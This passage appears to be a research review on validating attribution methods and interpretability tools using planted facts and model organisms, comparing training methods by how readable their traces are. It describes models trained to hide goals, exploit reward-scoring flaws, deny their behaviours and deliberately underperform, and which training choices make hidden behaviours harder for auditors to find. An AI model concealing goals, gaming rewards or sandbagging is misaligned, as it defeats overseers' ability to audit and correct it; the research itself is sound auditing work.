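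For the corrupted facts, gradient similarity and activation similarity had the same recall, but removing the top ten examples per entity left 1% of the swapped answers with gradient similarity and 20% with activation similarity. Jiao and colleagues tested only questions for which the original model had made the swap in all five attempts, so retraining alone could account for some of the decline. They don't report a figure for removing random examples, which would have shown how much. This is less of a concern for the difference between the two methods, because both were tested on the same questions.

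Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, designed an experiment around this distinction. They trained a tabular model, which predicts one column of a table from the others, on 5,000 artificial tasks. The program that generated the tasks recorded each one's provenance, such as whether it contained missing values or a "shortcut", a misleading correlation. The researchers therefore knew each task's attribution score and origin, and they could measure what groups of tasks contributed by removing them and retraining the model.

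Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest influence scores lowered the model's average AUC on 22 real datasets by 0.013. Random removals lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs. Removing the lowest-ranked 5% raised it by 0.003. The scores therefore identified tasks that mattered to performance, though removing the top 10% lowered AUC no more than removing the top 5%.

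TracIn did better than the influence function when judged by the provenance of the tasks it ranked highly, but worse when judged by the effect of removing them. When the researchers looked for the tasks behind the model's behaviour on data with shortcuts, shortcut tasks were 1.81 times as common in TracIn's top 5% as in the whole collection, and 1.60 times as common in the influence function's. But removing top-ranked shortcut tasks did more damage than removing random shortcut tasks by 0.023 for TracIn and 0.030 for the influence function. The difference of 0.007 is small next to the variation between random removals in the main test, so the *DATE-LM* results are stronger evidence that the two tests can rank methods differently.

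Influential examples may also not contain the fact at all. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues found that word matching was better than their gradient method at retrieving passages that stated a fact. The gradient method was better at finding passages that raised the probability of the answer when the model trained on them for one more step. Some of these passages only reinforced common names or the typical answers to that type of question. The two kinds of passage overlapped more in larger models and after more training. Their test measures the effect of an additional training step, which may differ from the effect of removing a passage before training.

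### From planted facts to diffuse abilities

A model's recall of a natural fact may not depend on a few identifiable documents. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that mentioned both entities in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two if that entity was fairly rare. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The second model could still draw on typical answers and related facts, and the filter may have missed sentences that refer to a person only by pronoun, such as "She was born in France."

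The removed sentences clearly mattered for 261 facts, which only the first model had learned. For these facts, of the ten sentences that one influence method ranked highest, 19% on average contained both entities and 66% contained only one. A planted-fact test would count most of the ten as errors. Some may be, but sentences that mention only Warsaw can also make "Warsaw" a more likely answer.

What a model learns about grammar is spread even more widely across its training sentences. The same researchers removed sentences with words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore". Accuracy at telling correct from incorrect uses fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model had depended on those sentences as a group. For reflexive pronouns, at most 30% of the top-ranked sentences contained a reflexive pronoun, but many others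 were related. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", because both require it to match a pronoun to "boy".

Good recall on planted facts shows that an attribution method can find a small, distinctive set of documents when the model could not have learned the answer elsewhere. The method may still be unable to identify where a model learned to reason about arithmetic or write a persuasive letter. Millions of documents may each contribute a little to such an ability, and others may make up for any that are missing. No complete list of those sources exists, so recall cannot be calculated, and a document that looks irrelevant could still have contributed.

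Researchers can still plant a whole category of data and measure its effect. For example, the artificial word problems that Bordt and Pawelczyk added to pretraining made their model much better at new problems of similar length. An attribution method should assign those problems, as a group, much more influence on this improvement than an equally large random sample of other text. It need not rank any particular problem highly, since the others could probably have replaced it. Bouadi and colleagues found some support for measuring influence by group. Across repeated runs, the average rank correlation was 0.85 for the influence scores of individual tasks and 0.91 for scores summed by task type.

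## Planted behaviours as tests of interpretability tools

Like attribution methods, tools for reading a model's internals need tests with known answers. Suppose such a tool indicates that a model has a hidden preference for Italian food. Nobody has a full list of what an ordinary model has learned, so nobody can say whether the tool is right. Researchers therefore train a model organism, which is a model with a behaviour they chose, and check whether the tool finds that behaviour.

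Researchers often test interpretability tools in an auditing game, in which the investigators do not know what behaviour was planted. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues organized in 2025, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the scoring of its answers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a varied set of behaviours in *AuditBench*. They also trained their models not to admit to these behaviours, because investigators could otherwise find them by asking, without a special tool.

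Such tests assume that a planted behaviour looks the same inside the model as one that arose in ordinary training. This is doubtful, because researchers usually plant the behaviour by narrow finetuning, in which nearly all the data concerns one topic. *Narrow Finetuning Is Different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) points out that the loss then leaves most of the model's behaviour unconstrained, so odd side effects can develop. If a side effect reveals the topic, a tool can score well by detecting that side effect and still miss a natural behaviour.

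### What narrow finetuning leaves behind

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such a side effect. They ran the original and finetuned models on the same 10,000 passages of text unrelated to the finetuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the finetuned model's and averaged the differences over the passages.

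The researchers read these average differences in two main ways. The first, Patchscope, inserts the difference into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, and records which word it produces. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the most probable word was "Culinary". The second, steering, adds a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model writes. One model had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

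The researchers tested 33 model organisms from four families, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts through synthetic document finetuning, six had been trained on harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat lover. An agent based on GPT-5 received the readouts and could send five prompts to both versions of a model. It identified at least the broad topic of the finetuning for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no readouts. It gave a largely complete description for 30% with the readouts and 1% without them.

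Minder and colleagues attribute much of this success to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by leaning towards cakes at every token, whatever the text. To test this, they reset the finetuned model's activations along the average difference:

new activation = h + (u · (h₀ − h)) u

Here h is the finetuned model's activation, h₀ is the original model's, and u is the average difference scaled to length 1. If u = (1, 0), h = (6, 7) and h₀ = (2, 5), the new activation is (2, 7), so only the component along u changes. The reset made all three tested models worse at predicting the finetuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the difference came from overfitting. The result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear because resetting unrelated directions also made it worse.

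Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace. Narrow finetuning left traces so strong that the agent did just as well when the finetuned model was compared with a version from before chat training, even though the difference then also included everything the model had learned from chat training. A tool that passes this kind of test may therefore be of little use for finding what a company's broad training has taught a model.

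Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens the traces. The researchers kept 40,000 planted documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Adding even 4,000 made a clear difference, and with 40,000 of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the broad topic. But Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well, so the traces may have been harder to read partly because the belief was weaker. A fair comparison has to keep the strength of the behaviour constant.

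### The Model Organism Lottery

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, made that comparison. They planted three harmless behaviours in two models with about 1 billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Some of the resulting models accepted eight false facts about baking cakes, some favoured Italian dishes when discussing food, and some brought up submarines in military contexts. The researchers used three kinds of training data:

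- Demonstrations are conversations in which the model shows the behaviour.
- Synthetic documents, like those used to implant false claims, convey the behaviour indirectly.
- Preference pairs contain two replies to the same request, only one of which shows the behaviour. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to favour that reply.

They used each kind with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six methods, all of which add the behaviour to a finished model. For the seventh, integrated DPO, they repeated OLMo's original preference training, which used 378,301 pairs, but altered or added pairs that made up less than 2.5% of the total. They trained 61 models in all, including those from repeat runs with other data orders and a second source of submarine data.

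The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data to match the strength of each behaviour across models. They measured strength by counting how often the behaviour appeared in replies to 435 relevant prompts. For OLMo, the rate rose from 3% before training to 23–31% for the false baking facts, from 3% to 9–15% for Italian food, and from 21% to 75–81% for submarines in the main comparison. Nearly all rates were within six percentage points of the integrated model's. The behaviours appeared in at most 1% of replies to unrelated prompts. The researchers left the submarine models trained on synthetic documents out of the main results because an investigator could often guess the OLMo versions' behaviour from their ordinary output.

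They then applied four tools to the difference between each organism and the model it was trained from. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens converts activations into next-token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. The other two tools were steering and the Jacobian lens, which Sutradhar and Roger also used in their work on prompted claims. For the oracle and steering, a language model that did not know the behaviour guessed it from the output, and another model graded the guess. The two lenses had an easier test, in which a judge who knew the behaviour picked out the relevant words.

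The table shows the logit lens results for the OLMo submarine models. The last column gives the average probability of words related to the behaviour, measured in the final layer.

| Training method | Replies mentioning submarines | Probability of relevant words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Separate DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Separate DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
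| Demonstrations, unmixed | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The models mention submarines about equally often, but the logit lens readings differ by a factor of 20. Testing the logit lens only on the last model would make it look far better than testing it only on the first.

Integrated DPO made behaviours hard to find, which was the clearest trend among the seven methods. Under the activation oracle and steering, models trained this way had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score for every behaviour and both base models. The logit lens gave one exception. The integrated DPO model had the highest reading among the OLMo models with a preference for Italian food, but that reading came from a middle layer where, according to the paper's appendix, such readings did not rise above the noise.

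It is less clear why integration has this effect. The integrated models learned the behaviour during normal training, but their data also contained dozens of unrelated pairs for each planted one, rather than just one. Their training also started before the preference stage, so the difference the tools examined included everything else the models learned in that stage. This setup is closer to how a natural behaviour would arise, but the experiment does not separate the three possible causes.

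Most other trends did not carry over from one behaviour to another. The ranking of the remaining methods changed with the behaviour and the tool, and sometimes with the base model. Mixing in unrelated data, which had worked well for Minder and colleagues, lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The results may differ partly because Szablewski and colleagues retuned the training to keep the behaviour equally strong and used at most 1,440 examples for document training, far fewer than 40,000.

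Submarine models trained on fully synthetic data were generally harder to read than those trained on adapted real conversations. The order of the data made little difference, so random variation between runs probably does not explain the main results. But the researchers tested the effect of order only on the baking facts, which the tools rarely found anyway.

### Teaching the behaviour through another model

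Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 models by distillation, finetuning a clean model (the student) on replies from a model that already had the behaviour (the teacher). They paired OLMo teachers with Gemma students and Gemma teachers with OLMo students to prevent subliminal learning. The table shows the activation oracle's average accuracy, with students matched to their teachers in how often they showed the behaviour. It leaves out students whose teachers had the behaviour only because of an instruction in their prompt.

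| Models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of demonstration-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of separate-DPO teachers | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated-DPO teachers | 4.8% |

Average accuracy was lower for the students with every behaviour and both base models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student learns from replies that show the behaviour in a model's ordinary style. Distillation from a DPO teacher also takes much less compute than repeating a whole training stage, so it is a practical way to add difficult cases to a test.

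Interpreting these models without the original for comparison was harder still. An auditor of a commercial model may have no harmless version to subtract, and then even the modest scores above would be too optimistic. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders on 12 Gemma models, and the results on unrelated prompts rose above the noise for only one of them.

The experiments used small models and harmless behaviours, so deception in a much larger model could look quite different. Matching a single rate may also not be enough. In their online summary of *The Model Organism Lottery*, the researchers say they suspect the methods still produce differences in behaviour that this rate does not capture.

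### Damage to general ability

One such difference is how well the model does everything else. In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace argue that training a model only to show a behaviour can damage its other abilities and distort the results of interpretability tests. They propose comparing every organism with its original model on five measures:

- how often it shows the behaviour, both with the trigger and with the trigger removed
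- its knowledge, measured by MMLU and by tests in the relevant field
- the quality of its replies in ordinary conversation
- whether a judge can distinguish its written reasoning from the original model's, where 50% accuracy is ideal
- how many of the words decoded from its activation differences on unrelated text are relevant to the planted behaviour, ideally none

They applied these checks to 80 models from Pando, a published collection in which each model follows a hidden rule, such as one for when to buy a car. Conversation quality was 86% of the original model's, and the score for natural reasoning was 47%. Retraining the models with DPO brought both much closer to the original. The more a model's knowledge and conversation improved, the more the logit lens tended to improve at recovering its rule.

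They found a similar pattern in 19 models from the *Lottery* collection, where the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Damage can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, whereas the traces Minder and colleagues found make a tool look better. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. Something else about the training could cause both the damage and the poor readings.

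Their own model organisms show that the relationship can also reverse. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to make biased medical decisions, such as choosing a low dose for Asian patients or diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women. Among models with the racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in those with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those with better conversation quality (−0.40), so no single correction for damage would work for both.

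Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over training on demonstrations, and they advise against mixing in chat data by default. In all six comparisons, mixing made the model's reasoning easier to tell from the original model's, partly because the model copied the style of the added data. With one dataset, 11.1% of its reasoning used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Their unmixed medical models had hardly any readable traces in their activations, so mixing had little to remove. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as the behaviour can tolerate, but they worked with models that had strong traces. Measuring the traces first would show which advice applies.

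Another remedy is to move the finished model part of the way back towards the original:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × finetuned weights

At q = 1 the model is unchanged, and at q = 0 the planted behaviour is gone. One model favoured aggressive treatment for young patients. At q = 0.8 it did so as often as before merging, and its medical accuracy and reasoning were closer to the original model's. At q = 0.6 the behaviour had become too rare. A builder can try many values of q without further training.

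### Tools on behaviours nobody planted

Even in an undamaged model organism, a planted behaviour may pose an easier problem than a natural one. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours from models' replies to real users and found their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had apparently caused it.

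An agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It could read the conversation and, in some runs, use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in plain language. None of the three improved its predictions, although similar tools had helped investigators with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt. In the guessing game, an investigator can look for active concepts that nobody has mentioned, one of which is likely to be the secret word. The names "max" and "min" are already in the prompt, so finding them in the activations does not show that they caused the mistake. The plain-language tool's descriptions explicitly included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

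This result supports the doubts about planted behaviours, but the comparison is limited because both the origin of the behaviour and the task changed. Finding an unknown preference is different from predicting the effect of a known edit. Asking the same kind of question about planted behaviours would show how much of the failure comes from the task. The researchers also barred tools that intervene on the model, such as steering, because using them could come close to running the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict.

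### Reasons to keep using model organisms

Researchers have few alternatives to planted behaviours when testing tools meant to find things that nobody can check directly. Minder and colleagues remain optimistic about model organisms, provided that builders make them harder and more realistic. Karvonen and colleagues defend their own test similarly. Its answers are of no direct use, since anyone could edit the prompt and see what happens, but a tool that fails the test deserves less trust when the answer is unknown.

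How realistic a model organism must be depends on its purpose. In *Three Types of Model Organism*, Ward (2026) distinguishes worst-case, natural and constructed organisms. Worst-case organisms should be harder to deal with than any real model, natural ones show how a problem could arise in realistic training, and constructed ones imitate a feared model as closely as possible. A worst-case organism can behave unnaturally and still be a good test of a safety method, but it may not be harder than the real case if its activations reveal its training topic. For constructed organisms, Ward suggests building several in independent ways and placing more confidence in behaviour they share.

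The dispute over Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) is partly about this distinction. The group found that published model organisms followed instructions less well than their original models and chose less consistently between options. Some models from *AuditBench* also leaked their training data. In 15.2% of 18,584 completions, they mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from their synthetic documents, often in reply to prompts unrelated to AI.

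One of the *AuditBench* researchers replied that the broken reasoning Arcadia also reported probably came from training those Qwen models without reasoning, and that the benchmark's main results used Llama models instead. Another commenter argued that the models lost very little general knowledge, and that a model trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow instructions less exactly. These are fair objections to calling the models broken, but they don't explain the leaks. A third commenter's group ranked a model's completions by how much more likely they were under the organism than under a reference model. The group reported that this revealed the planted behaviour in 73% of cases on *AuditBench*, more than any other tool tested there. A future model that hides its goals would have no such documents to leak.

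Some builders have begun to run these checks themselves. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that deliberately underperforms on hard software vulnerabilities but not on easy ones. Its general abilities are close to the original model's, and the evaluation also tests whether its preferences are consistent.

### What a fair test needs

A test of interpretability tools should include several behaviours, each planted by several training methods and in more than one base model. Models with the same planted behaviour should show it equally often, and their builder should report that rate along with the checks on general ability. At least some models should learn the behaviour during a normal stage of training. Where that is too expensive, students of DPO-trained teachers are a reasonable substitute. Szablewski and colleagues advise against drawing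 conclusions from any single model, so evaluators should report an average and the spread between training methods.

The investigator should not know the behaviour or choose it from a short list. In the *Lottery* experiments, the judges for the two lenses did know it, and a judge looking for submarines will sometimes find naval words in a model without that behaviour. The researchers measured each tool's noise level by applying each behaviour's judge to models with a different behaviour. Including some models with no planted behaviour would also show how often a blind investigator wrongly reports one.

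A second investigator should work from the model's ordinary replies alone, with the same number of attempts. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour. Evaluations should credit a tool only with what it adds to such guesses. They should also report results with and without access to the original model separately, because an auditor who lacks the original cannot use a tool that needs it for comparison.
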